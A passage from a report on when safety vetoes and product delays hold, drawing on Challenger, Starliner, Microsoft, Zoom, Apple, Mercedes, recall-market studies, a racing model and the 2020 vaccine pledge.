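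Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next morning, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position "in order to accommodate a major customer". The officials who made the final launch decision did not know about the objection. Mulloy and his boss telephoned one of them, Arnold Aldrich, late on the night before the launch to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the rings. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched had he known about the 53°F recommendation.

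After an O-ring failed in 1985, NASA placed a formal launch constraint on the boosters that could have stopped the flight. The shuttle could not fly until someone resolved the problem or signed a waiver. Mulloy had the power to sign and did so for six flights in a row, without Aldrich or the officials above him knowing.

Hardy and Mulloy said they had challenged weak data as they would have in any review, and the data Thiokol presented were weak. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger. The full flight record was stronger evidence, but nobody charted it that evening. When the commission later plotted every earlier flight, including those without damage, it found damaged rings on all four launches below 65°F and on only three of about 20 warmer ones. A drug trial's board would have had a statistician whose job was to compare all the cases.

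### Starliner in 2024

After Challenger, NASA set up a safety office outside the shuttle programme. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry because foam had damaged its wing at launch. Engineers had asked for images of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, and managers had refused. The investigators found that NASA's safety staff still depended on the programme for money. NASA then gave its engineering and safety specialists a separate budget and chain of command, and a formal way to take a disagreement up to the administrator.

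By 2024 NASA was buying flights to the International Space Station from SpaceX and had hired Boeing to provide them too. Boeing's Starliner took off with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on 5 June 2024 for a trip of eight to 14 days. Five of its thrusters failed as it approached the station, and it could not move forward until four of them worked again. Ground tests suggested that a Teflon part swelled when hot and blocked the fuel. Engineers could not work out how much the thrusters could be used on the way home before failing again.

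On 2 August Boeing publicly declared its confidence in the Starliner capsule. On 24 August NASA decided to bring it back empty because, officials said, they did not understand the thrusters well enough. The astronauts waited until March 2025 to return in a SpaceX capsule. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) reports that NASA officials had been discussing how to avoid the silence that preceded the two shuttle accidents. This time, NASA did not treat the lack of proof that Starliner would fail as sufficient reason to fly the astronauts home in it.

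NASA's 312-page investigation report, published in February 2026 and based on 66 interviews, showed how close NASA came to flying the crew home in the capsule. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) recounts that some staff felt they had to show that the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. One person compared arguing against the majority to "pushing a rock uphill". Others described yelling in meetings, although NASA's programme manager had said in 2024 that there was none. The report also found that a thruster on the crew capsule failed during the empty return, leaving only one to control the same movement. If that one had failed too, a crew on board would have died.

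The investigators were harsher about the decision to launch. Thrusters had failed on both earlier test flights, in 2019 and 2022, and NASA accepted the risk without finding the root cause. It had deliberately taken a hands-off approach to Boeing's design work, so it lacked the data to judge the capsule properly. NASA also admitted that its goal of having two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions. According to Michigan Public (2026), the agency's new head, Jared Isaacman, said that more than 30 launch attempts had led to "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue".

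NASA will not fly another crew on Starliner until Boeing has fixed the thrusters. Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026) reports that an uncrewed flight could come in December 2026 or January 2027 and that a crewed flight is planned for 2028. Boeing is also redesigning the thruster valves.

### What makes a veto bind

| | Torcetrapib, 2006 | Challenger, 1986 | Starliner's return, 2024 |
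|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the schedule | Mostly: outside experts, paid by Pfizer | No: Thiokol's managers wanted to keep their customer | Partly: NASA wanted Boeing to succeed |
| Own access to the data | Yes, and Pfizer had none | Engineers had it, but the officials who decided did not | Partly: NASA tested thrusters but knew too little about the design |
| Limit set beforehand | Customary for such boards | Yes, but the booster manager could waive it | No clear limit for the thrusters |
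| "No" as the default | Not for the trial, but for sale | On paper, but reversed that night | Disputed for weeks, then yes |
| Public cost of overruling | High | None, because few people knew | High |

A veto can fail without anyone overruling it, as Thiokol's did. Hardy had promised to respect a "no", so the only way to launch was to get Thiokol to change its answer. Thiokol did so in private, and the only written recommendation it sent from Utah after the meeting was to launch. The public consequences of overruling a veto protect it only if the veto holder puts the objection on record before the argument starts. Pfizer could not have pressured its board in the same way, because it could not see the results until the board had decided.

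The boards that monitor drug trials are only partly independent. The drug company chooses and pays their members, just as Boeing pays the engineers who certify its aircraft for the FAA and AI companies appoint their own safety committees. But board members usually have careers elsewhere, and their reputations would suffer more from missing a deadly side effect than from disappointing one sponsor. They also judge a question that the company agreed to in advance. This may be why the boards kept their authority even during the pandemic in 2020, when companies paused vaccine trials to investigate individual illnesses.

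Limits set beforehand help most when the person who wants to launch cannot lift them, but a board can only set limits for harms it thinks of. A default of "no" also covers harms the board didn't foresee and known problems that nobody can measure. NASA knew that Starliner's thrusters might fail again but not how much use they could take before they did, and it was right to treat that uncertainty as a reason to keep the crew off.

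It was also unusually easy for NASA to say no, because a SpaceX capsule could bring the astronauts home. In the waiting condition, this lowers C, the cost of delay. Before the launch, NASA had seen having a second supplier as a reason to take more risk with Boeing, since it wanted to keep both, but in August having two made caution easier. Apollo-era crews and the astronauts on Columbia had no such alternative, and the decision is much harder for a manager who must choose between a doubtful capsule and no capsule.

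Starliner landed safely without Wilmore and Williams, so they would probably have survived the trip. Anyone who wants to weaken the next veto could cite the safe landing. Steve Stich, the programme manager, said afterwards that NASA had still made the right decision, because it had not been confident that the thrusters would work.

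## Customers and public criticism in software and cars

A company that writes software for homes and offices needs no approval before sale, and its licence terms disclaim nearly all liability for flaws. It also usually faces nobody with the power that NASA's safety specialists had to take their doubts about Starliner to the head of the agency. The main outside pressure to delay a release is therefore R, the company's own loss of trust and sales after a failure, so software delays come close to showing the effect of reputation alone.

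### The Windows stand-down

In July 2001 Code Red, a worm (a program that copies itself between computers without anyone's help), infected about 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. It exploited a flaw in the web server that Microsoft shipped with Windows. A second worm, Nimda, followed in September, and the research firm Gartner advised businesses hit by both worms to start looking for a different web server immediately. Apache, a free alternative, already ran most of the world's websites.

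Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) includes an engineer's account of how the team behind .NET, a new set of tools for programmers, stopped work in autumn 2001 to hunt for security flaws. In January 2002 Bill Gates, the company's chairman, told all 50,000 employees to put security ahead of new features. A larger halt followed in February, when the Windows division stopped writing new code.

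Microsoft planned a one-month halt, according to Directions on Microsoft (2002). *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* (Olavsrud, 2002) quotes Gates as saying that it took nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million. Olavsrud counted 8,500 engineers, while Microsoft (2003) reported more than 11,000 engineers and ten weeks. With either count, the cost was roughly $10,000 an engineer, about two months of pay and overheads, so the $100 million probably excludes any lost sales. That amount was little more than one day of Microsoft's revenue.

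The halt delayed the next version of Windows for servers, Windows Server 2003, which went on sale in April 2003. Microsoft had originally hoped to release it by the end of 2001, but gave up that date before Gates wrote his memo, according to eWeek's *Security Initiative Delays .Net Server--Again* (2002). In March 2002 Microsoft moved the release to the end of that year. Cherry's *Windows .NET Server Delayed* (2002) reported that Microsoft hinted at security as the reason, but added that other development problems might also be involved. Security work therefore probably explains part of the delay of nearly sixteen months.

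Linux, a free operating system, was becoming more common on servers at the time. But a business whose programs ran only on Windows couldn't switch to it in two months, and it could keep buying Windows 2000 while it waited, so Microsoft's C was modest.

The work changed the product. Microsoft switched off more than 20 services in Windows Server 2003 or cut their privileges, and the web server that Code Red had attacked no longer ran unless the customer turned it on. eWeek counted 24 security bulletins for the new system and 62 for Windows 2000. The new system still had serious holes, and in August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through one that it shared with older versions.

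### The final security review

Microsoft could not stop all development every time it worried about security, so it built security checks into ordinary work. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the process. A central security team assigns an adviser to each product team at the start of a project. Two to six months before the software is finished, the central team carries out a final security review to determine whether the product is secure enough to release to customers.

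The product team fills in a questionnaire and sits for an interview. The reviewers then recheck bugs once marked as security problems and later reclassified as harmless. They also check whether the software would withstand attacks recently reported against similar products. For a major release they try to break in, sometimes with outside contractors. If they succeed often, the product team is supposed to return to the stage of work that let the flaws through, because patching only the ones the reviewers found would leave others like them.

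Rechecking the reclassified bugs is a particularly good rule. General Motors left a deadly ignition switch in its cars for a decade after classifying the defect as an inconvenience, and nobody outside the group that made that decision was responsible for reviewing it.

The review is weaker than the vetoes that worked in drug trials. Lipner and Howard wrote that it is "not simply a pass/fail exercise", and they do not describe refusal as the default. It shows the product team and top management how well the software would resist attack. The reviewers are independent of the product team but not of Microsoft. Still, the review strongly affected which features Windows Server 2003 left switched off. By 2005 Microsoft was making the whole process compulsory for software that handles personal data, connects to the internet or runs in organisations.

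### Zoom's 90 days

Zoom's video meetings had at most 10 million daily participants in December 2019. By March 2020, with offices and schools closed, they had more than 200 million, and many more people were examining the product. The BBC's *Zoom boss apologises for security issues and promises fixes* lists the problems they found. Zoom had sent user data to Facebook and had wrongly claimed to use end-to-end encryption, which would have prevented even Zoom from accessing the calls. A flaw on Mac computers let attackers take over the webcam and microphone. Strangers also guessed meeting numbers and joined to shout abuse or show pornography.

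Customers began to leave Zoom. SpaceX and NASA stopped their staff from using it, and DW's *Zoom rolls out new security measures* (2020) reported bans by several countries and organisations. Digital Trends' *Zoom boss Eric Yuan insists its missteps are now behind it* mentioned reports that New York City's education department had also dropped it.

On 1 April 2020 Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, apologised and announced a 90-day freeze on all new features except those for privacy, safety or security. Zoom (2020) reported on 1 July that it had released more than 100 such features, that three outside firms had tested the platform for weaknesses, and that 36 security chiefs from other organisations were advising it. It had not finished its promised report on requests for users' data.

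Zoom's rivals used the time to expand their own services. Google made Meet free, and Fortune (2020) reported in late April that Meet was adding 3 million users a day and had passed 100 million daily participants. Microsoft's Teams had 200 million and Zoom 300 million, according to HotHardware's *Zoom Admits It Misled With 300 Million Daily Active Users Claim*. These figures count someone who joins four meetings as four participants, which Zoom had obscured by calling its participants "users". In June Microsoft raised the size limit for a Teams meeting from 250 people to 300. Pressman (2020), in *Microsoft Teams, Google Meet add more features to catch up to Zoom*, still called Zoom the top app.

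The freeze did not visibly hurt Zoom. Its revenue in the quarter to 31 July was $663.5 million, up 355% from a year earlier (Zoom, 2020). Zoom had postponed only new features, and it kept signing up customers for the flawed service while repairing it. A full pause would have been much more expensive and would also have cut off schools that had no other way to teach.

Zoom responded quickly once the public criticism came, but the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading claims, alleged in November 2020 that the company had misdescribed its encryption since at least 2016. For most of that time, few people outside Zoom had much reason to check. Zoom settled by agreeing to a security programme and paid no fine.

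### Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as the signature feature of its new Copilot+ PCs, due on sale on 18 June. The feature took frequent screenshots so that an AI model running on the computer could search them. Microsoft's 2005 rule for software that handles personal data covered products like this, yet security researchers who examined an early copy found that Recall stored text from the screen in a database without its own encryption. One of them, Alexander Hagenah, published a tool that collected the data, and Help Net Security's *TotalRecall shows how easily data collected by Windows Recall can be stolen* (2024) reported it on 5 June.

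Two days later Microsoft announced changes. Recall would be off unless the user turned it on, users would have to prove their identity to open it, and the search database would be encrypted. The company still planned to launch on time, but on 13 June it dropped that plan and said it would first release Recall to volunteers who test early versions of Windows. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) contains both announcements.

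Researchers clearly caused the changes to Recall on 7 June, but the postponement six days later may have had another cause. Axios' *Microsoft slows Recall release to test security* (2024) noted mounting scrutiny in Washington. On the day of the postponement, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified to a House committee about security failures that had let Chinese hackers read American officials' email. The government was one of Microsoft's biggest customers, and Smith had just promised it that security came first.

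Microsoft released Recall to all owners of suitable PCs on 25 April 2025, ten months late. The computers had gone on sale on time, and Microsoft advertised their speed and battery life instead of Recall. Axios' *Microsoft makes delayed AI Recall feature available* (2025) reported that the company acknowledged it may have lost some momentum. Apple, Microsoft's main rival, gained little from the delay because it was also struggling to deliver the AI features it had promised.

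The rebuilt version of Recall did not win people over. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft’s Recall feature raises new security concerns despite overhaul* describes a new tool from Hagenah that gets around the encryption by taking the data after the user has logged in. Early in 2026 Windows Central's *You won* cited unnamed sources who said Microsoft considered Recall a failure in its current form. Giret (2026) reported in *Microsoft and its PC Partners Are Phasing Out the "Copilot+" Brand* that the computers' name was also being dropped by September. In October Huculak (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* that Microsoft was testing a replacement that saves only what the user chooses. Ten months of engineering could not satisfy the many users who seem to have objected to the idea of Recall as much as to its security.

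### Apple's photo scanning

Apple announced on 5 August 2021 that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud storage. The phone would turn each photo into a short code and compare it with the codes of images that child-protection groups had already identified. Apple's staff would look at an account only after about 30 matches.

Privacy advocates mostly objected that once phones could search for one kind of picture, a government could demand that they search for another. More than 90 civil-society groups asked Apple to drop the plan. In mid-August a developer extracted the fingerprinting software from an existing version of the iPhone operating system, and within hours a researcher had made two different images with the same fingerprint. Apple replied that the extracted software was not the final version and that a second check would catch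 such false matches.

On 3 September, eleven days before it unveiled that year's iPhones, Apple postponed the plan so it could collect advice and make improvements. In December 2022 it said it had dropped the plan for good, and it began letting users encrypt their iCloud photos so that Apple could not see them.

Apple lost almost nothing by waiting, since nobody would have bought an iPhone for this feature, but the delay harmed children. Apple's rivals already searched for abuse images on their own servers, and in 2020 Facebook made about 20 million reports to the American clearing house for such material while Apple made 265. In December 2024 people whose abuse appears in these images sued Apple for abandoning the plan. Whether the postponement made the world safer depends on how likely governments were to misuse the system, and the fingerprint trick did little to change that likelihood.

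### Facial recognition in June 2020

Police in Minneapolis killed George Floyd on 25 May 2020, and protests against police racism spread across the United States. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it no longer sold general-purpose facial recognition. On 10 June Amazon barred police from using its Rekognition software for a year. The next day Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a federal law governed it.

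Researchers had been reporting errors in commercial face-analysis programs for two years. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph and found that they misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, repeated the test. The three companies named in the first study, among them IBM and Microsoft, had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's program, which the first study had not tested, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women.

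The audit of facial analysis software is the closest this subject comes to a controlled experiment on public criticism. It is imperfect because the companies might have improved without the bad publicity, and Amazon argued that guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching a face to an identity. The audit led companies to build better products, but they stopped selling them to the police only after mass protests.

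None of the three gave up much business. Microsoft said it had not been selling facial recognition to American police anyway, and Amazon's best-known police customer was a single sheriff's office in Oregon. Large specialist suppliers such as NEC kept selling, and so did Clearview AI, a start-up that searches billions of photos copied from the web. The next year Clearview claimed more than 3,000 American agencies as customers. Police could still get the technology, so the halts mainly changed who sold it to them.

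Some of the companies' restrictions on facial recognition have also lasted longer than others. Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft kept its ban, and in 2024 it forbade American police to use its OpenAI-based cloud service for facial recognition. Congress did not pass the kind of law Microsoft wanted in the five years after the company announced its ban. In 2023 IBM signed a contract worth about £55 million to build a British government system that includes face matching. IBM said this was consistent with its promise because the system was not for mass surveillance.

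### The Mercedes A-Class

In October 1997, days after Mercedes-Benz began selling the A-Class, its first small family car, the Swedish magazine *Teknikens Värld* put one through its swerve test. The driver steers sharply left and then right, as if to avoid a moose. The car rolled over at about 60 km/h. Newspapers across Europe printed the pictures, and German reporters mocked the A-Class because a Trabant, the small car of communist East Germany, could manage the manoeuvre.

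Mercedes first suggested that the test was too extreme to matter. Within days it promised different tyres and electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to keep a car on course. At the time, carmakers reserved that system for expensive models. On 11 November, about three weeks after the test, Mercedes stopped deliveries for 12 weeks to refit the cars. No regulator had ordered it to stop, whereas Toyota kept selling in 2010 until officials reminded it of its legal obligations.

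The repairs and the halt cost about 300 million marks, on top of the 2.5 billion Mercedes had spent on developing the car. Volkswagen launched a new Golf that autumn, so dissatisfied buyers had an alternative, but most people on the waiting list kept their orders. Mercedes sold more than a million cars of that first generation. By 1999 it fitted stability control to every passenger car it made, and competitors followed. American regulators later estimated that the system prevents about a third of single-vehicle car crashes, and they made it compulsory from the 2012 model year.

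Suzuki responded differently to a similar test. In 1988 the American magazine *Consumer Reports* tipped a Suzuki Samurai, a small off-road vehicle, onto two wheels and rated it "not acceptable". Suzuki kept selling the car without redesigning it, and later sued the magazine's publisher. American sales fell from about 80,000 in 1987 to fewer than 10,000 in 1989. Yet NHTSA had declined to order a recall, finding that the Samurai rolled over about as often as similar vehicles and that the magazine's test had no sound scientific basis. Customers can quickly stop buying a product, even a safe one, because of evidence that a regulator would reject.

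### When criticism is enough

| Halt | Could outsiders check the fault cheaply? | Could customers leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, 2002 | Yes, the worms spread in public | Slowly |
| Zoom, 2020 | Yes, once they looked | Within a day |
| Recall, 2024 | Yes, with an early copy | Yes, by not turning it on |
| Apple's scanning, 2021 | The fingerprints, but not future misuse | Slowly, because changing phones is a nuisance |
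| Facial recognition, 2020 | Error rates, but not how police used it | The police could, but the people they searched for could not |
| Mercedes A-Class, 1997 | Yes, on any test track | Yes, before delivery |

Criticism led to the best repairs when outsiders could demonstrate a fault and the company could fix it. Hagenah's tool let anyone check the claim about Recall, and Microsoft responded with specific changes. When critics feared how a product would be used rather than a fault in it, companies could only abandon the product or wait for the argument to die down. Vioxx met neither condition, because only a large trial could show the danger and patients did not know they had a reason to switch.

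The table also omits a cause. Nearly all these companies could keep selling their main product during the halt, so C was low. Windows 2000, Zoom's meetings, Copilot+ PCs and iPhones all stayed on sale. Mercedes was the exception, but it could buy a ready-made repair from a supplier. Size also matters, because a famous company has a lot of trust to lose on its other products. This is partly why Google kept its chatbots from the public until a rival released one. Clearview had no other products and no household customers, and two years of hostile press barely affected its sales.

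### What recalls cost in the market

Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman tried to measure R in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985) by following the share prices of American drug and car companies around recalls. The companies' losses were far larger than the direct cost of taking products back, and a drug recall cost a company about 6% of its value. George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly rechecked the car recalls in 1988, corrected errors in the data and found little sign that investors reacted. The drug result fits the pattern better than the car result, because a patient can switch pills at the next visit to the pharmacy.

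A company can also lose a lot of money by doing the right thing. In 1982 someone put cyanide in capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, and seven people in the Chicago area died. Tylenol's maker, Johnson & Johnson, was not at fault but recalled 31 million bottles within days. Mark Mitchell estimated in 1989 that the affair had reduced the company's value by about 14%, or $1.24 billion. Tylenol, sold in tamper-resistant packaging, regained most of its market share within a year.

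Studies disagree on whether investors punish early or late recalls more. Yubo Chen, Shankar Ganesan and Yong Liu (2009) examined 153 recalls of American consumer products and found that share prices fell more for companies that acted early than for those that held out. They suggested that investors took a prompt recall as a sign of a serious problem. But Meike Eilert and colleagues (2017) found that carmakers' share prices fell further the longer they took to issue a recall after an investigation began. Investors also punished the slowest drug companies in Kim's study.

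The difference may come from what investors already knew. In Eilert's sample, a public investigation was under way, so investors could see a delay and were not very surprised by a recall. In Chen's sample, the recall was often the first news of the defect. If this explanation is right, managers have the least reason to expect any reward for honesty when only they know about a fault, which is the situation Mao, Dong and Lee modelled. Outside testers help because once they find a fault, the manager is no longer the only one who knows about it.

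In two studies by Jonathan Karpoff and co-authors, companies' reputational losses differed according to whom they had harmed. In 2005 Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly studied 478 environmental violations by American companies and found that share prices fell by about as much as the fines and clean-up costs, so almost none of the fall reflected lost reputation. In 2008 Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin found that when companies had deceived their investors, the reputational loss was more than seven times the legal penalties. The difference fits the exception that Polinsky and Shavell made for harm to people who are not customers.

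Equifax, which collects records of people's debts and sells them to lenders, is a similar software case. In 2017 hackers stole the records of about 147 million Americans through a flaw that Equifax had known how to patch for two months. Most of them had never chosen to deal with the company and could not leave it. Lenders kept buying its reports, and its revenue rose by about 1% in 2018. Regulators and lawsuits cost the company more, and in 2019 it agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with them.

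## What competition does to a safety delay

Zoom could freeze new features for 90 days because it kept selling its existing meeting service, and Apple lost no iPhone sales by shelving its photo scanner. A delay costs much more when a rival is about to launch the same thing. The waiting condition treats that cost, C, as fixed, but C depends on what the rival decides, and the rival is making the same calculation.

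### Two companies with the same choice

In the first section's example, waiting for more tests would have saved a company $28 million in expected losses but cost it $50 million, so it shipped without waiting. Suppose a rival has a similar, equally untested product. Only $5 million of the $50 million is the cost of selling later. The other $45 million is business the company loses if the rival launches first.

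If both companies ship now, neither gets ahead of the other. Each gains the $5 million and takes on $28 million of extra risk, so each ends up $23 million worse off than if both had waited. If only one ships, it also wins customers worth $35 million to it and comes out $12 million ahead. The company that waited loses its $45 million. (The two figures differ because the early seller has to offer discounts.)

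| What the company gets, in $m | Rival waits | Rival ships |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 0 | −45 |
| Company ships | +12 | −23 |

Shipping is better for the company whatever its rival does. It earns $12 million instead of nothing if the rival waits, and it loses $23 million instead of $45 million if the rival ships. The rival reasons the same way, so both ship, even though neither has misjudged the danger and both would be better off if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table also leaves out most of the harm to other people. Each company expects to pay only a tenth of the $2 billion in harm that a failure would cause, so each untested launch adds $72 million of expected harm to others.

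A promise to wait doesn't help here, because a company that believes its rival's promise still earns $12 million by breaking its own. The companies need a rule that someone enforces. A fine of more than $22 million for launching untested would make waiting the better choice whatever the rival did. With a fine between $12 million and $22 million, a company would wait only if it expected its rival to wait. Requiring approval before sale avoids having to set a fine, since neither company could ship without it. A promise alone might hold only if the companies expected to face the same choice repeatedly. A company that cheated would gain $12 million once and then lose $23 million in every later round, so cheating would lose money overall as long as the chance of another round stayed above about a third. Each company would also have to notice when the other skipped its tests.

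A small change to the numbers makes each company's best choice depend on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose that if a company skips tests its rival has carried out and its product then fails, it looks especially reckless and loses another $400 million in trust. At a 5% chance of failure, that costs $20 million on average, so shipping alone now yields −$8 million instead of +$12 million. A company that expects its rival to wait will now wait too. If it expects the rival to ship, it will still ship, because shipping loses $23 million and waiting loses $45 million.

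In this second case, each company needs only assurance that the other will wait, so no punishment is necessary. With these numbers, a company should wait only if it is at least 73% sure that its rival will. A false rumour that the rival has booked its launch event could lead both to launch. A public commitment, an agreed test schedule or a look at each other's results can be enough to prevent this.

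The two cases are hard to tell apart from outside, because a company in either one can say it would wait if its competitors did. That is true in the second case, but in the first the company would ship anyway. Which case applies depends on how much a company gains by launching alone, which in turn depends on how easily customers move and how long they stay. Airlines keep a jet for decades, so American Airlines' 2011 order from Airbus was enough to make Boeing give up on an all-new aircraft.

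### When a recall can bankrupt a rival

*I Don't "Recall"* (Kim, Koenigsberg and Ofek, 2022) models this choice when a failure leads to a recall. In the model, testing takes time but guarantees that the product has no defects. A company that skips testing reaches the market sooner and may win the early buyers, but it may also have to recall the product, which costs money at once and makes the product harder to sell afterwards.

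In the model, as in the first case above, competition can push both companies to skip the tests. As customers' tastes become more varied, the temptation to skip them first grows and then shrinks. The later decline makes sense because when tastes differ a lot, each company has buyers that a rival can't easily take.

In the model, a costlier recall often makes companies more careful, except when a recall could drive a company out of business. In an invented example, each company is worth $100 million and has a 5% chance of a recall if it ships untested. If a recall costs $90 million, shipping untested costs the company $4.5 million on average. If a recall costs $150 million, it would bankrupt the company, but the company can't lose more than the $100 million it has, so the average cost of shipping untested rises by only $0.5 million.

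If the rival has also rushed, it now faces bankruptcy too. Suppose its collapse would bring a surviving competitor $30 million in extra sales during the months when a tested product would still be in the laboratory. Later sales don't count, because a company that had tested its product would win those too. The chance that the rival fails and the company doesn't is 4.75%, so the extra sales are worth about $1.4 million on average. The heavier penalty has therefore made rushing about $0.9 million more attractive.

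The benefit goes to companies that are already selling, and rivals move fast, as Toyota's did in 2010. But Toyota survived its recalls, and Merck survived after Vioxx. The perverse result occurs only when one recall could put a company out of business, so it applies much more to start-ups than to the large firms in most of this report's cases. When small companies are racing, a regulator can therefore do more by requiring the tests than by raising the penalty for failure. Shavell's point about liability that exceeds a company's assets supports the same conclusion.

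### Evidence that racing lowers quality

It is hard to show that competition makes products worse, because the most competitive products may also be the hardest to make. The best evidence comes from structural biology, where teams compete for credit instead of sales. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Teams have to deposit their results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well every structure fits the experimental data, using a calculation the researchers can't influence. The database also records when each team collected its data and submitted its result, and it shows when two teams were working on the same protein at once.

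Hill and Stein modelled a scientist who can keep improving a result or publish it before someone else does. In the model, scientists hurry more when being first is rewarded much more than being second, and when a competitor is likely to be at a similar stage. The most important proteins attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will do their worst work on them.

To test this, the study took 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein. It estimated how important each one had looked beforehand by predicting its citations from facts the scientists would have known at the start, such as the gene involved and how many papers already discussed the protein. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were about 60% more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th, roughly 10% against 6%. Teams finished the 90th-percentile structures about two and a half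 months faster, out of a typical 21 months or so, but the quality was lower by 0.7 standard deviations, a large gap.

Difficulty alone does not seem to explain why structures of important proteins are lower in quality. When Hill and Stein controlled for the size of the molecule, which predicts quality well, the gap shrank by only about a tenth. They then looked at about 4,200 structures from publicly funded groups whose job was to map as many proteins as possible. These groups published only 19% of their structures in journals, against 83% for other laboratories, so they had much less reason to race. Quality fell less with importance in their work, although difficulty should have affected them just as much.

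The gap shrank by about a quarter but remained when the study compared structures from the same laboratory, so it was not only due to careless scientists choosing famous proteins. Finally, Hill and Stein ran a survey experiment with researchers in several sciences and randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Those who believed they were in a close race planned to work faster and run fewer quality checks.

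In a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), the same two economists found that teams that lost these races received 21% fewer citations than teams that won. That fairly small penalty was apparently enough to make people skip checks. A company that expects to lose most of a market by losing a race has a stronger motive to skip them.

Other teams later solved the same proteins again and recovered most of the lost quality. This was wasteful, since improving a structure usually means repeating the experiment for about $120,000. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. Later work can fix a poor protein structure, but it can't undo the harm that a rushed aircraft or drug does to passengers or patients.

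Studies of companies suggest the same thing but are less conclusive. *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry* (Ball, Shah and Wowak, 2018) compared 12 years of recalls with how much competition each drug faced, measured using the FDA's list of approved drugs and their equivalents. The sample covered 939 recalls by 64 companies, according to the University of Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business. Drugs that faced more competition had more recalls for manufacturing faults.

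Recalls for serious faults, which leave a company little choice, rose with competition, while recalls for minor faults, which are largely up to managers, fell. If competition only lowered quality, both kinds should have risen. The split suggests that competitive pressure lowers quality and also makes managers less willing to admit small problems, and the college's account raises the possibility that makers of generic drugs underreport them. The study can't rule out other differences between crowded and uncrowded markets. For example, drugs with many makers tend to be old and cheap, and a factory that earns little on each pill may skimp on quality however many rivals it has.

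In 2005 the medical device company Guidant recalled several of its implantable defibrillators, which shock a failing heart back into rhythm, after patients died. Guidant did not submit another new defibrillator to the FDA for six years, while its main competitors, Medtronic and St. Jude Medical, submitted new models in quick succession. To check whether this was typical, Ball, Macher and Stern (2019), in *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response*, linked every US recall from 2003 to 2015 of a device that posed a real risk to patients with the companies' applications for new devices, and measured how long each company took between applications.

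*Product Recalls and New Product Development* found that companies took longer to submit their next product after a recall of their own, and less time after recalls by competitors. A later version, presented by Stern, found smaller effects than the 2019 draft. One recall delayed a company's own next product by up to 43 days, costing it more than $10 million in revenue. A one-standard-deviation increase in competitors' recalls brought a company's next product forward by just over two weeks. Only companies that had a broad range of products or were publicly traded sped up in this way. In the 2019 draft, the response was strongest in markets with few competitors, where each company stood to gain the most.

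A manager deciding whether to recall a device therefore has to expect delays to the company's own new products and faster launches by competitors, on top of the repair costs, which makes keeping quiet more attractive. But the study found no sign that companies that submitted devices sooner after a recall went on to sell worse products. They saved only two weeks, which a large company might do by finishing the paperwork for a device that was nearly ready. The FDA also reviews these devices before they go on sale and may catch what a hurried company misses.

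### The Covid-19 vaccine race

In 2020 several drug companies were racing to sell a Covid-19 vaccine, which almost everyone wanted, and the leaders held back together. Pfizer, working with the German company BioNTech, and Moderna both began their large final trials (Phase 3) on 27 July. President Trump kept saying that a vaccine could be ready by the election on 3 November. On 30 August the head of the FDA, Stephen Hahn, said that the agency might authorise one before the full trial results were in. *Covid-19* (Dyer, 2020) reported a poll in which 78% of Americans worried that politics was driving vaccine approval more than science was. Russia had already registered a vaccine in August, before its large trial had started.

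On 8 September the heads of nine companies published a joint pledge to apply for approval or emergency authorisation only after a Phase 3 trial that met the requirements of regulators such as the FDA had shown their vaccine to be safe and effective. The companies were AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi.

The pledge still let a company apply with partial data from an unfinished trial, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Vaccine CEOs issue safety pledge amid Trump’s quest for pre-election approval*. Pfizer and BioNTech had said they might have results in October, six months before their trial's main completion date. Mezher (2020), in *Drugmakers, FDA try to build public confidence in COVID vaccine decisions*, quoted the cardiologist Eric Topol, who called this "a serious disappointment" and wanted a promise to finish the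 trials first. Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School pointed out that the pledge did not specify what kind of trial would count. The pledge also did not commit the companies to publishing their data.

On the same day, news broke that AstraZeneca had stopped its trials around the world two days earlier because a British volunteer had developed a serious neurological illness. British regulators let the trial there resume on 12 September. The FDA wanted safety data from the company's other studies and kept the American trial on hold until 23 October. Johnson & Johnson stopped its trial on 12 October over an unexplained illness. It announced on 23 October that the trial would restart, after the company and its data monitoring board had found no clear cause.

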